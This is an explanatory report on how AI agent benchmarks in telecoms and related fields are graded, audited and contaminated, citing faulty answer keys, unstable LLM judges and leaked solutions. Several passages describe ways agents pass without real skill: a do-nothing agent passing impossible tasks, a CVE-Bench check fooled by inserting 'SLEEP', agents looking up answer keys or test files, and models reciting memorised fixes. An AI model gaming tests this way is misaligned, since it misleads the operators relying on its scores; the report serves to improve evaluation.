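In one task, a customer's phone is in airplane mode and has a loose SIM card. The customer, John Smith, says it has shown "No Service" for hours. In the published example, the agent looks up his account and asks about airplane mode. Smith turns it off, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, which the phone shows as invalid, and Smith takes it out and puts it back. The status bar now shows a strong signal, and the task's only assertion, that the phone is connected, holds.

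The program produced 2,285 tasks, and the team selected 114 with a balanced mix of complaints and difficulty levels, ranging from two faults to nine. Each task also gets one of three settings for the customer's personality. In the hard setting, the customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is baffled by terms like "VPN" and worries that restarting the phone will erase treasured photos.

Unlike the shop and airline tasks, the telecom tasks use only the assertions for grading. This is fair to an agent that finds another way to make the repair. But each assertion checks only one condition, so the grading can miss unwanted changes that a database comparison would catch. An agent that fixed John Smith's signal but also switched on roaming he had not asked for would still pass.

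Errors by the simulated customer can also turn a competent agent's attempt into a false fail. Reviewers read 50 telecom conversations and found such customer errors in 16% of them, including 6% where the error made the task impossible to complete. For the shop, the figures were 40% and 12%. Barres and colleagues credit the lower telecom rates to the phone, which limits what the customer can do and supplies facts that the customer would otherwise have to invent. That explanation is plausible, but 6% of 50 is only three conversations, so the true rate of these task-blocking errors could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

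The faults also match the agent's policy more closely than real faults match a support manual. A language model wrote the policy from the finished tasks and their solutions, and the team then refined it, so it was written with exactly the tested faults in mind. A real manual leaves some faults out and covers many that a given agent will never meet. All 114 tasks also draw on the same 15 groups, so they are related in the same way as questions about one alarm log.

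Despite its name, the domain tests customer support. Its results would be useful evidence for an operator choosing a helpline model, but choosing a model to retune cells requires a benchmark that includes network equipment.

### Tasks from live networks

Xiao and colleagues built the application half of TeleCom-Bench from real problems on large commercial networks. They gave telecom agents these problems along with performance figures for every 15 minutes, configuration snapshots and fault logs. They then applied the agents' changes to the live network, within safety limits, and compared indicators such as users' data rates before and after. They kept a run only if the indicators improved by a statistically significant amount and no alarm reported degraded performance. Senior engineers then reviewed these runs and corrected flaws in the reasoning.

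The team cut these runs into 5,236 items of six types:

| Step | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition | Say what kind of job the request is | 2,174 |
| Entity extraction | Pick out details such as places, cells and times | 365 |
| Event verification | Check from the data that the reported problem is real | 146 |
| Tool invocation | Choose tools and fill in their arguments | 585 |
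| Root cause diagnosis | Work out what caused the problem | 983 |
| Solution generation | Propose a repair | 983 |

In one extraction item, the model is given a request to optimise cells near a metro entrance that are overloaded in the early morning, and it must return the place and time in a fixed format. About two-fifths of the items test only intent recognition, so an average score across all items would give an operator little idea of how well a model repairs faults.

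The tasks come from live networks, but the model receives only the recorded context for a single step and writes an answer without interacting with a network. A wrong diagnosis therefore does not affect the repair item, whereas a deployed agent that misdiagnosed a fault would go on to repair the wrong thing.

Xiao and colleagues class all six types as structured questions, which they grade by exact match. Exact match suits a place name or a time, but it is much harder to justify for repairs, because engineers can often clear a fault in more than one way and the live trial showed only that one of them worked. The models tested in the paper score far lower on repairs than on diagnosis, and working repairs marked wrong could account for part of the gap.

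Testing the reference repairs on a live network is still a strength that few benchmarks have. But the rule for keeping runs also excludes any fault the agents could not fix. Suppose 70 of every 100 faults on a network are routine and 30 are hard, and the agents fix 60 of the routine ones and 5 of the hard ones. Hard faults then make up 8% of the benchmark but 30% of the faults on the network. A model that fixes 95% of routine faults and 40% of hard ones would score about 91% on the benchmark but about 79% on the network's full mix of faults.

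The same rule probably removes cases where the right decision was to leave the network alone, since doing nothing rarely produces a significant improvement. It can also let in some wrong diagnoses, because resetting a circuit board may clear a fault whatever the cause, and traffic sometimes falls on its own after a busy period. The engineers' review should catch some of these, but the paper doesn't report how many runs failed the live test or how many the engineers corrected.

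### Energy analysis

Customer-service benchmarks can be graded by inspecting a database at the end of the task, but energy analysis usually produces a figure with an explanation, which has to be graded differently. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) presents 243 tasks about US electricity markets, written by experienced practitioners. Of these, 107 involve retrieving and analysing market data, 86 involve interpreting rules and documents, and 50 involve building quantitative models.

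In one of the harder tasks, the agent has to calculate the most a developer could pay per megawatt of capacity for a battery in west Texas and still earn a 13% return over 15 years. The battery earns money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. The task specifies the battery's efficiency, the cost of wear, limits on how far it may charge and discharge, and which years of prices to use. The agent has to retrieve the prices, simulate the trading and work backwards from the return to the purchase price. Its tools fall into nine categories, including live market data, electricity tariffs, regulatory filings, weather and battery optimisation.

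Some tasks come in two versions, one that names the data source and one that leaves the agent to find it. Comparing results on the two separates skill at analysis from knowing where to look, which is a large part of an analyst's expertise.

Answers to such tasks vary too much in form for exact matching, so the benchmark uses LLM judges. For purely numerical tasks, the judges compare the agent's figure with the expert's. For tasks that mix figures with text, a model lists up to five essential points from the expert's answer, and human experts review the list. The accuracy score is the share of those points that the agent gets right. The judges also rate the agent's method and its sources from 1 to 5, and an agent that reaches the right figure with invented data loses marks for method.

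Three models from different companies act as judges, and the final score is the median of their scores. If two judges give 0.8 and the third gives 0.2, the result is 0.8. This protects against one outlying score but not against a mistake that two judges share. Two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, were also among the seven models that Akinpelu and colleagues tested, which is not ideal.

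Unlike in customer service, there is also nobody to answer the agent's questions. The instructions tell it to answer in a single attempt, and a request for clarification counts as a failure. In the τ-bench shop, an agent that never checks with the customer breaks the policy. Each rule suits its setting, but a model that has learned to follow one could do badly on the other test for reasons unrelated to its technical skill.

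Judges are instructed to check units, signs and time periods, which should catch errors like the one with cell 17. They can also allow a margin of error, for example 10%, since two competent analysts may get slightly different figures for a battery. Graders in other fields can't automatically apply the same margin. Because dBm is a logarithmic unit, a 10% margin around 43 dBm covers about 7 to 54 watts, so a model that left cell 17 at its original 10 watts would pass.

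## Expert audits of answer keys and automatic graders

Experts can measure how often a grader is wrong by marking each attempt themselves and comparing their verdicts with the official ones. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, did this for 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks. Three experts reviewed the requests, the tool calls and their results, the changes to the simulated environment and the final replies, then resolved their disagreements. Their final verdicts differed from the official marks on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

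| Benchmark | Grader | Agent tested | Tasks | Marks the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Program: final database and checks on the reply | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | Program: syntax trees and final state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

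The results don't clearly favour either programs or LLM judges. τ²-bench's program had the lowest error rate, but the Berkeley leaderboard's programs did worse than the judge in MCP-Atlas. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.

For the Berkeley leaderboard, Vaghasiya and colleagues closely examined 50 multi-turn conversations. The grader marked 25 as failures, 20 of them because the final state differed from the reference. In some of these 20, the agent had left out a necessary action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request, or the grader ended the conversation before the agent could correct a mistake. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 were real failures.

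### Two disputed marks

In one τ²-bench task, a customer asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. The grader still failed it because it searched the reply for "1628", a total that wrongly included $920 for the reservations the customer had asked to cancel. Since the answer key was wrong, a better text search would not have prevented this false fail.

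The audit's example of a false pass is less clear. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return function. The agent passed because the answer key was an unchanged database and no other check required a return.

Vaghasiya and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it achieved what the user wanted. But τ²-bench's written policy sometimes forbids what the user wants, and an agent that rightly refuses would fail by that standard. In *SABER*, an earlier audit, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon reached the opposite verdict on a similar retail task. They removed the return from the answer key because they read the policy as forbidding irreversible actions once a customer asks for a human. Whether the agent in the newer audit deserved its pass depends on why it transferred the customer, which Vaghasiya and colleagues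 don't explain.

### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

LiveMCPBench had the highest rate of rejected marks, and its scores were also unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on the same 95 tasks 23 times. The score ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. An operator who compared two products on one run each could easily choose the worse one.

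Some of this variation comes from the agent, which may take different steps each time, and the rest comes from the judge. The default grader has a model write a list of criteria for each task and then mark the attempt against that list. The model writes a new list in every run, so the same attempt can be graded against a strict list in one run and a lenient one in another. People had written out the steps for each task, but the software uses those steps only if the model fails to produce a list. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is also weaker than the one the benchmark's paper recommends.

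Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that their reruns can't separate the agent's variation from the judge's. An experiment to do so would save the transcripts of one run and have the judge mark them many times. Any spread in those scores would come from the judge alone. Repeating this with a fixed list of criteria would show how much of the spread comes from rewriting the list. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so if the judge alone produced a standard deviation of 4 points, the agent's share would be

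√(5.4² − 4²) ≈ 3.6 points

The published figures allow a rough check. If every task had a 69.4% chance of passing, independently in each run, the standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. That is close to the observed 5.4, but it assumes that every task's result depends on chance. If 50 of the tasks had the same result in every run and the other 45 were coin flips, the standard deviation would be only 3.5 points. Even allowing for the small number of runs, the true standard deviation is unlikely to be below about 4.2. So either most of the marks are close to coin flips, or something changed many of them together in some runs, such as a temporary tool failure.

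Variation in the agent is unreliability that the operator would still face after deploying the product in the network, whereas a better judge would remove the variation that comes from judging. The 30.5% rate of rejected marks probably depends on the run too, since another run would have produced different marks for the experts to check.

### Weak points of the audit

Vaghasiya and colleagues tested one agent on each benchmark. A grader that rejects a valid alternative repair errs only when an agent chooses that repair, so another agent could have produced a different error rate. The table also can't show that one grading design is better than another, because the tasks differ as well as the graders.

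The audit covered all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks and nearly all of the retail tasks (112), but the paper doesn't say how the team picked 200 of the Berkeley leaderboard's several thousand items. One passage also says the experts inspected "each flagged instance". If somebody had already picked out suspicious cases, 18.5% would be too high an estimate for the benchmarks as a whole.

The review took 89 hours, or 10.8 minutes per task. If all three experts read every attempt, each spent less than four minutes on it on average, which is quick for a long conversation with many tool calls. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed before they settled their differences. This omission is important because two experts in the public-health audit by Harris and colleagues agreed only modestly better than chance on whether questions were valid.

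The team also promotes its own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so it benefits from finding faults in other benchmarks. The paper contains at least one mistake itself, since it places the $708 flight task in τ²-bench's retail domain.

Cuadron and colleagues correctly list one of the cancelled reservations under the airline domain. They found a different fault in what appears to be the same task. In their reading of the policy, the agent had to upgrade the reservation to business class before cancelling it, but the answer key specified an upgrade to economy. Vaghasiya and colleagues accepted the expected tool calls and objected only to the $1,628. Each of these careful reviews seems to have found a fault that the other missed or didn't consider a fault.

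The audit still has value, because the $708 case is easy to check by hand and an error rate half as high as the reported one would still matter. But the 18.5% is best read as a rough figure for these agents on these tasks.

### The airline tasks in τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues checked every airline and retail task in the original τ-bench. They found faults in the answer keys for 24 of the 50 airline tasks. They also judged that the simulated customer's instructions lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" when the account has two, and the grader accepts only one of them.

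Some faulty keys reward the wrong behaviour. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the key includes a $150 certificate. One wrong key can therefore produce both kinds of error, failing an agent that follows the policy and passing one that breaks it. Other keys require the agent to book tickets in the wrong passenger's name, charge for bags that should be free, or cancel a reservation before the customer has said which one to cancel.

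Some of the 24 faults would not affect whether an agent passes. One key, for example, contains unnecessary flight searches and a calculation, but these leave the database unchanged, so an agent that skips them can still pass. This may be why Cuadron and colleagues put the highest achievable score at roughly 70%, even though nearly half of the tasks had faults.

They then corrected the tasks, clarified the instructions and tested three models on both versions, averaging over three runs:

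| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 rose from last place to first. Its 34-point gain is more meaningful than its change in rank, because the gain is well outside the margin of error for 50 tasks, while the 6 points that separated the three models on the original version are within it. A buyer who relied on the original score would have badly underestimated GPT-5.

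Rabanser and colleagues instead left out the 24 faulty tasks and used the other 26. Their team at Princeton publishes results for 13 agents on each version of the benchmark. The average accuracy is 44.4% in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which includes the faulty tasks, and 62.0% in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which excludes them. If the same 13 agents appear in both, they passed about 25% of attempts at the faulty tasks.

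Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, also improved. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it as 1 minus the average gap between the two. The mean score across agents rose from 0.54 to 0.68, so the average gap shrank from 46 percentage points to 32. Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure of each of ten tasks and gets nine right. If the answer keys for four of those nine are wrong, the agent seems to succeed only half the time and looks badly overconfident. A telecom operator who planned to send low-confidence cases to an engineer might then reject a confidence signal that worked.

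Removing tasks instead of correcting them may have left an easier set, because tasks with complicated rules are probably more likely to have faulty keys. Some of the rise in accuracy may come from that. With only 26 tasks left, the best agent's 83.1% has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of tasks alone, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either way.

Cuadron and colleagues say that the successor, τ²-bench, inherited some of these faults, but Barres and colleagues describe checking and revising the airline and retail tasks for it. The $708 case suggests that at least one wrong answer key remained.

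### When the correction is wrong

Corrections to an answer key are also judgements and can be disputed. In another of the 24 airline tasks, a customer claims that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the original key, the agent looks up the reservation but doesn't change it. Cuadron and colleagues changed the answer so that the agent cancels. This is debatable, because an agent that accepts an approval it can't verify is easy to trick, and the original task may have been testing for this weakness. Removing the task would avoid the dispute but would also lose that test.

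The software that auditors use can also fail. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) studies audits that change the wording of a question and check whether scores change only when they should. It covers two small models and five safety benchmarks, none about tool calling, and reports the mistakes in its own procedure.

One program changed the labels on the answer options, but the change never reached the scoring code, so the questions were identical to the originals and any model would have looked perfectly robust. Another program could parse only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. A test of social stereotypes had its scoring reversed, so a model that almost always preferred the stereotype received 0.99, which indicated near-perfect fairness.

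Li and colleagues introduced one of the bugs while repairing another. Their new scoring program compared the probabilities of two words, but it searched for them only among the model's 50 most likely next words. On most items neither word was there, so the program returned a default answer. The resulting numbers looked plausible, and the team noticed the bug only when they inspected the raw outputs. They recommend that auditors publish a log of every such mistake, with the wrong number and how much the repair changed it.

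This was a single case study, so it shows that these mistakes happen but not how common they are. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) provides similar evidence from software engineering, describing recurring errors in quality labels for programming tasks. Some tests were labeled adequate even though they required an exact error message that the task description never mentioned. Vaghasiya and colleagues relied on people reading transcripts, which avoids most of the bugs that Li and colleagues found, but a public log would still help readers judge their 92 disagreements. They promised to release the records but had not done so when the paper appeared.

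### An agent that does nothing

Some faults are easy to find without experts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The benchmark's designers had deliberately made those 38% impossible, for example by having the customer ask to change a non-refundable ticket, so an agent could pass them by changing nothing. Four of the 13 agents on Princeton's leaderboard for all 50 tasks score below 38%.

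A competent agent should also leave the database unchanged in these tasks, so the do-nothing agent's passes are correct, but they aren't evidence that it understood the rules. A benchmark of network alarms would have the same weakness if many of the alarms needed no action. An operator can measure a do-nothing agent's score with very little effort and use it as a baseline for the other scores.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks. They checked whether only an agent with the relevant ability could solve each task, and whether a pass meant that the agent had solved it. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults on each criterion. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, one of the checks passed any agent that put the command "SLEEP" somewhere in a database query, even if the attack failed. This inflated scores by 32.5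 percentage points.

Errors that lower scores often appear after a benchmark is released. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks stopped working properly because websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

### Repairs to Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks to complete by typing commands, had similar problems. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026, although the dataset's page on Harbor lists 26. Nine tasks depended on outside resources that had changed. Eight had resource limits too tight for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Others had instructions that contradicted the tests. In one, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests required the dialect of a different database system.

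The announcement reports that no task remains unsolved in the repaired version. Some of the previously unsolved tasks were broken, though a reader might reasonably have attributed the failures to the limits of current models. Tasks that every model fails are therefore a good place to start looking for faults.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Even with that correlation, 12 of the 19 agents could each have moved two places. The choice of version could therefore affect an operator's decision between closely ranked agents, but would not affect a decision between a very strong agent and a very weak one.

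Many of the repairs began with reports from users, including the model developer Z.AI, whose work contributed to 11 of them. These reports are useful but probably lopsided, because a developer has much more reason to report an unfair failure than a pass its agent didn't earn. However, Harbor's page mentions changes that make the tests harder to exploit, so not all the repairs favoured the agents.

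### From a true success rate to a score

Let t be the share of attempts that are really correct, a the chance that the grader fails a correct attempt, and b the chance that it passes a wrong one. Then

observed score = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

The hypothetical operator's 90 passes out of 100 could come from 95 correct attempts, if the grader failed six of them and passed one of the five wrong ones. They could also come from 80 correct attempts, if the grader failed two of them and passed 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The second model makes four times as many mistakes as the first, and the score can't tell them apart. With good estimates of a and b, the operator could work backwards:

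t = (observed score − b) / (1 − a − b)

This is a reason for audits to report false fails and false passes separately, along with the number of official passes and fails. Vaghasiya and colleagues give the direction of the errors only for τ²-bench, where they found eight false fails and three false passes in 112 tasks. These partly cancel, so the official score was only 4.5 percentage points too low, although 9.8% of the marks were wrong. The rate of wrong marks is therefore a poor guide to the error in the average score. It matters more when the operator looks at individual results, for example to find which faults a model can't repair.

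Grading errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader fails 3% of correct attempts and passes 20% of wrong ones. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would score 96.2%, and about four in five of its recorded failures would be correct attempts. A model that is wrong only 0.1% of the time would score 96.9%, less than one point higher, despite making a tenth as many errors. Leading agents are approaching this range on some benchmarks. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 87.4% on the repaired tasks, equivalent to failing about 11 of the 89. Three remaining faulty tasks could account for about a quarter of those failures.

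If a and b are the same for every model, grading errors shrink the differences between models but don't change their order. In practice, a and b can differ a lot between models. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested six models on the 70 tasks of Tool-Veritas, and the benchmark's grader agreed with experts on 95.5% of the 420 attempts. In all 19 errors, the grader failed an attempt that the experts had passed. The experts passed GLM-5, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-4o mini on 64 tasks each, while the grader passed them on 62, 61 and 58. A leaderboard based on the grader would have put GLM-5 almost 6 percentage points ahead of GPT-4o mini, even though the experts scored them equally.

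Grading errors can also make an agent look more or less consistent than it is. Cuadron and colleagues found retail tasks in which "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake" were both acceptable reasons for cancelling an order, but the answer key allowed only one. An agent that always cancelled the right order but gave each reason in half of its attempts would look inconsistent, even though it did the job every time.

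A key that no correct attempt can satisfy has the opposite effect. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five will be marked as failing all five, and the measure used by Rabanser and colleagues treats five identical results as perfect consistency. This may help explain why average outcome consistency was 0.52 on both Princeton's full airline set and the clean one, even though accuracy was almost 18 points higher on the clean set. Removing the faulty tasks also removed some results that were consistent only because the agent could not pass.

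The same problem affects the operator's choice between Model A, which always fails the same ten items about one manufacturer's equipment, and Model B, which fails at random. If the vendor took the answers to those ten items from an outdated manual, Model A might have no weakness. Nobody could learn this from the scores, even by repeating the test, so someone who knows the equipment would have to read the ten failures.

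False passes are harder to find because there is no obvious reason to check a pass. They are also the more dangerous error in a test of configuration changes. If a model correctly raises the power of cell 17 but also switches off a neighbouring cell, a grader that checks only cell 17 will pass a change that could cause an outage. The operator should have engineers read every failure and a random sample of the passes. At the 10.8 minutes per task that Vaghasiya and colleagues report, reading all 100 attempts would take about 18 hours.

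Software can reduce that work where answers can be checked. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an agent that reviews answer keys for database questions by running queries on the database, then writes a report for a human expert. A similar tool could test network answer keys in a simulator, but an engineer would still have to decide whether the simulator behaves like the operator's network.

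## Experiments on contamination and on models that recognise a test

Even a perfectly graded score can mislead if the model had met some of the items before. The hypothetical operator wants to know whether a model that passed 90 of 100 fault-finding items would pass about 90 of 100 new ones. Suppose the model passes every item it has memorised and a share s of the others. If c is the share it has memorised, then

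score = c + (1 − c)s

If the model has memorised half the items, a score of 90% means that s, its accuracy on new faults, is 80%, so it would fail on new faults twice as often as it did on the benchmark. If it has memorised only five of the 100 items, s is about 89.5%, and ignoring the leak makes almost no difference to the operator. The operator therefore needs to know how much a leak raised the score, as well as whether there was one.

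### Leaks, study, practice and lookup

The developer may have trained the model on a web page that contains the invented question about calls that drop between cells 17 and 18, along with its answer. Such a leak makes a pass on that question poor evidence of skill.

The developer may instead have trained the model on the 3GPP specification that explains neighbour lists. This is legitimate even if the benchmark question comes from the same page, because engineers learn the subject from the same documents and the operator wants a model that has learned their contents.

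Practice on similar questions is harder to judge. A developer might have a language model write thousands of questions from telecom documents, then train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. Even if no test question appears in the training data, the trained model has learned how these questions are worded, what kind of passage they draw on and what kind of answer counts as correct. It won't have those cues when an engineer asks about a real fault.

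Lookup happens during the test. An agent with web access may find the published answer key or open a file on the test machine that holds the expected result. Looking up the 3GPP specification is acceptable, since the deployed product could do the same.

### How to detect exposure

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. Developers of leading models rarely give outsiders access to that data. The search also misses questions that have been translated, or paraphrased in a forum post. In telecoms it would also raise false alarms, because a question that quotes a 3GPP clause will match the specification itself. Benchmark authors can make the search easier by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files so that developers can find and exclude those files. The string does not help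 to find copies of the questions that somebody has posted on another site without it.

To test for contamination, outsiders can show the model the beginning of an item and ask for the rest. This assumes that the rest can't be worked out from knowledge of the subject. For TeleQnA's question about the size of a phone's buffer, a model could know the correct answer, 45 kilobytes, from a specification, but a specification wouldn't normally list the wrong options. A model that supplied all of them in the published order would almost certainly have seen the item. A failure to complete the item proves much less, since a model can benefit from having seen a question that it can't recite.

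Another approach is to reword the items or reshuffle their options. A model that has memorised "(b)" will get the question wrong if the neighbour list is now option (d), but one that has memorised the phrase "neighbour list" will still answer correctly, so this method misses some leaks. The method can also wrongly suggest a leak, because a model that never saw the item may be sensitive to wording.

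A twin test is a new set of items written to match an existing test. The rebuilt ImageNet is an example from image recognition. For language models, the best-known twin is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

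Twin tests rely on the new items being as hard as the old ones. Researchers can check this by giving both sets to people, or to a model that finished training before the original benchmark came out. If that older model scores 3 points lower on the twin, the twin is probably a little harder, and only 7 points of another model's 10-point drop need a further explanation.

Twins also need to be large. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 old items and 84 of 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

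√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 4.7 points

so the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point rise to a 15-point drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 90% to 85%, the operator would need about 680 items in each set. A small twin test that finds no significant drop is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

Testers can also use items that date from after the model's training. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected these scores, OpenAI built another version of the benchmark using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

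This method assumes that the tester knows when training ended, including any late rounds. New items can also closely resemble old ones. In telecoms, for example, a question about the newest 3GPP release may concern a clause that hasn't changed for years. If the clause is new, a model may get the question wrong because its knowledge is out of date, which isn't evidence that it memorised older questions. Recent fault records from the operator's own network are less affected, because last month's faults mostly call for the same skills as last year's, and few outsiders could have trained on the records.

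### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, with three engineers on each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company no longer reports scores on it.

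One problem was faulty tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was that the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, but the bug report doesn't mention that name, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the task description.

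The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. That percentage represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model needed inside knowledge to pass any of those 82, it could score at most about 84% without it. The best published score had reached 80.9%.

The other reason was leaked solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 try to elicit memorised details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's description, official fix and tests, and had 15 turns to vary its questions. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the models revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

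All three models reproduced details of some tasks. The Gemini example is the most convincing, because the model received only the task's ID number and returned both the repair and wording from the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The GPT-5.2 example is a little weaker, because the prompt included part of the bug report, which said that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Anyone could guess from this that the repair checks for a missing username, but the model also stated that it checks for a missing password.

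Leaked solutions and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task never mentions, a skilled programmer will usually fail it, while a model that has memorised the original fix can pass. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. In one, the tests required an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included a statement that the web framework Django had added it around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about the same as the rise in the best score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

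The `edit_only` case also shows how hard it can be to distinguish contamination from legitimate learning. The model seems to have remembered Django's release notes, which web developers ordinarily read. This knowledge would be useful at work, but here it helped the model match a test that no user would care about.

OpenAI concluded that progress on the benchmark no longer reflects meaningful progress in real software work. That conclusion goes beyond its evidence, because OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, or how much lower the scores would be without the leaks. A twin test would have helped estimate that difference in scores. OpenAI was still probably right to stop using the benchmark to compare leading models.

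OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same kind of probe found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could recite a complete repair. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The leading pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair, and others omit a requirement that a model may guess. A benchmark with fewer leaks can therefore still give scores that are hard to interpret.

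### Training and testing on one telecom corpus

The telecom project Open Telco (OTel) is a good example of how researchers handle similar questions in practice. *OTel* (Tavakkoli, Paulk and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of training data and 30 models trained on it. AT&T, the GSMA and several universities contributed. More than 100 experts supplied about 1.1 million raw examples from standards, research papers and other telecom documents, and successive filters cut these to 326,767.

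The team trained the language models on 90% of the examples and tested them on the other 10%. Each test question came with a retrieved telecom passage, and GPT-4o mini judged the answer against that passage and a reference answer. Training raised the share of correct answers by 3.7 to 10.0 percentage points, depending on the model, and the best model reached 88.2%.

The paper gives the proportions of the split and the random seed, but doesn't mention keeping all questions from one document on the same side. If the team split the data question by question, a test question from a passage with k questions would have at least one companion in the training data with a probability of about

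1 − 0.1^(k−1)

The figure is 99% for a passage with three questions. The team removed near-duplicates, which should have caught reworded copies, but two different questions about the same passage can still share vocabulary, facts and a style of answer. Splitting by document would remove this overlap, although the test questions would still be produced by the same process as the training questions.

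The language models' gains are modest. Familiarity can explain at most the full gain of 10 points, unless training made a model worse at telecom questions in general. Rerankers, which order search results by relevance, gained much more. Their mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, rose from between 0.35 and 0.42 to more than 0.94. A reranker could achieve this by learning which telecom passages answer which questions, but also by learning how the project chose its irrelevant passages.

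Tavakkoli and colleagues trained separate search models on different portions of the raw data and tested them all on one common set. Depending on the portion, the model ranked the right passage first for between 3.9% and 71.1% of questions. They attributed the spread to noise in the data and used it to justify heavy filtering. Some portions may also have resembled the test set more than others, in which case the scores would measure resemblance as well as quality.

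The team acknowledge that they relied on held-out parts of their own corpus rather than independent benchmarks, which limits what the results show about other settings. They also ran less formal tests of search on separate groups of documents. Results were comparatively strong for open radio networks and weaker for academic papers and GSMA reference documents, a difference the overall score hides.

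Models trained for telecoms also did well on outside benchmarks in 2026. According to Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (2026), the university's TelecomGPT-R1 led the GSMA leaderboard on 22 June with an average of 89.6%. AT&T's OTel 2.0 later took first place, and Powell reports in *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live* that the top three models were all adapted to telecoms. OTel 2.0 started from Google's Gemma 4 and trained on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of telecom text. That text includes documents from seven standards bodies, which the GSMA itself collected and supplied.

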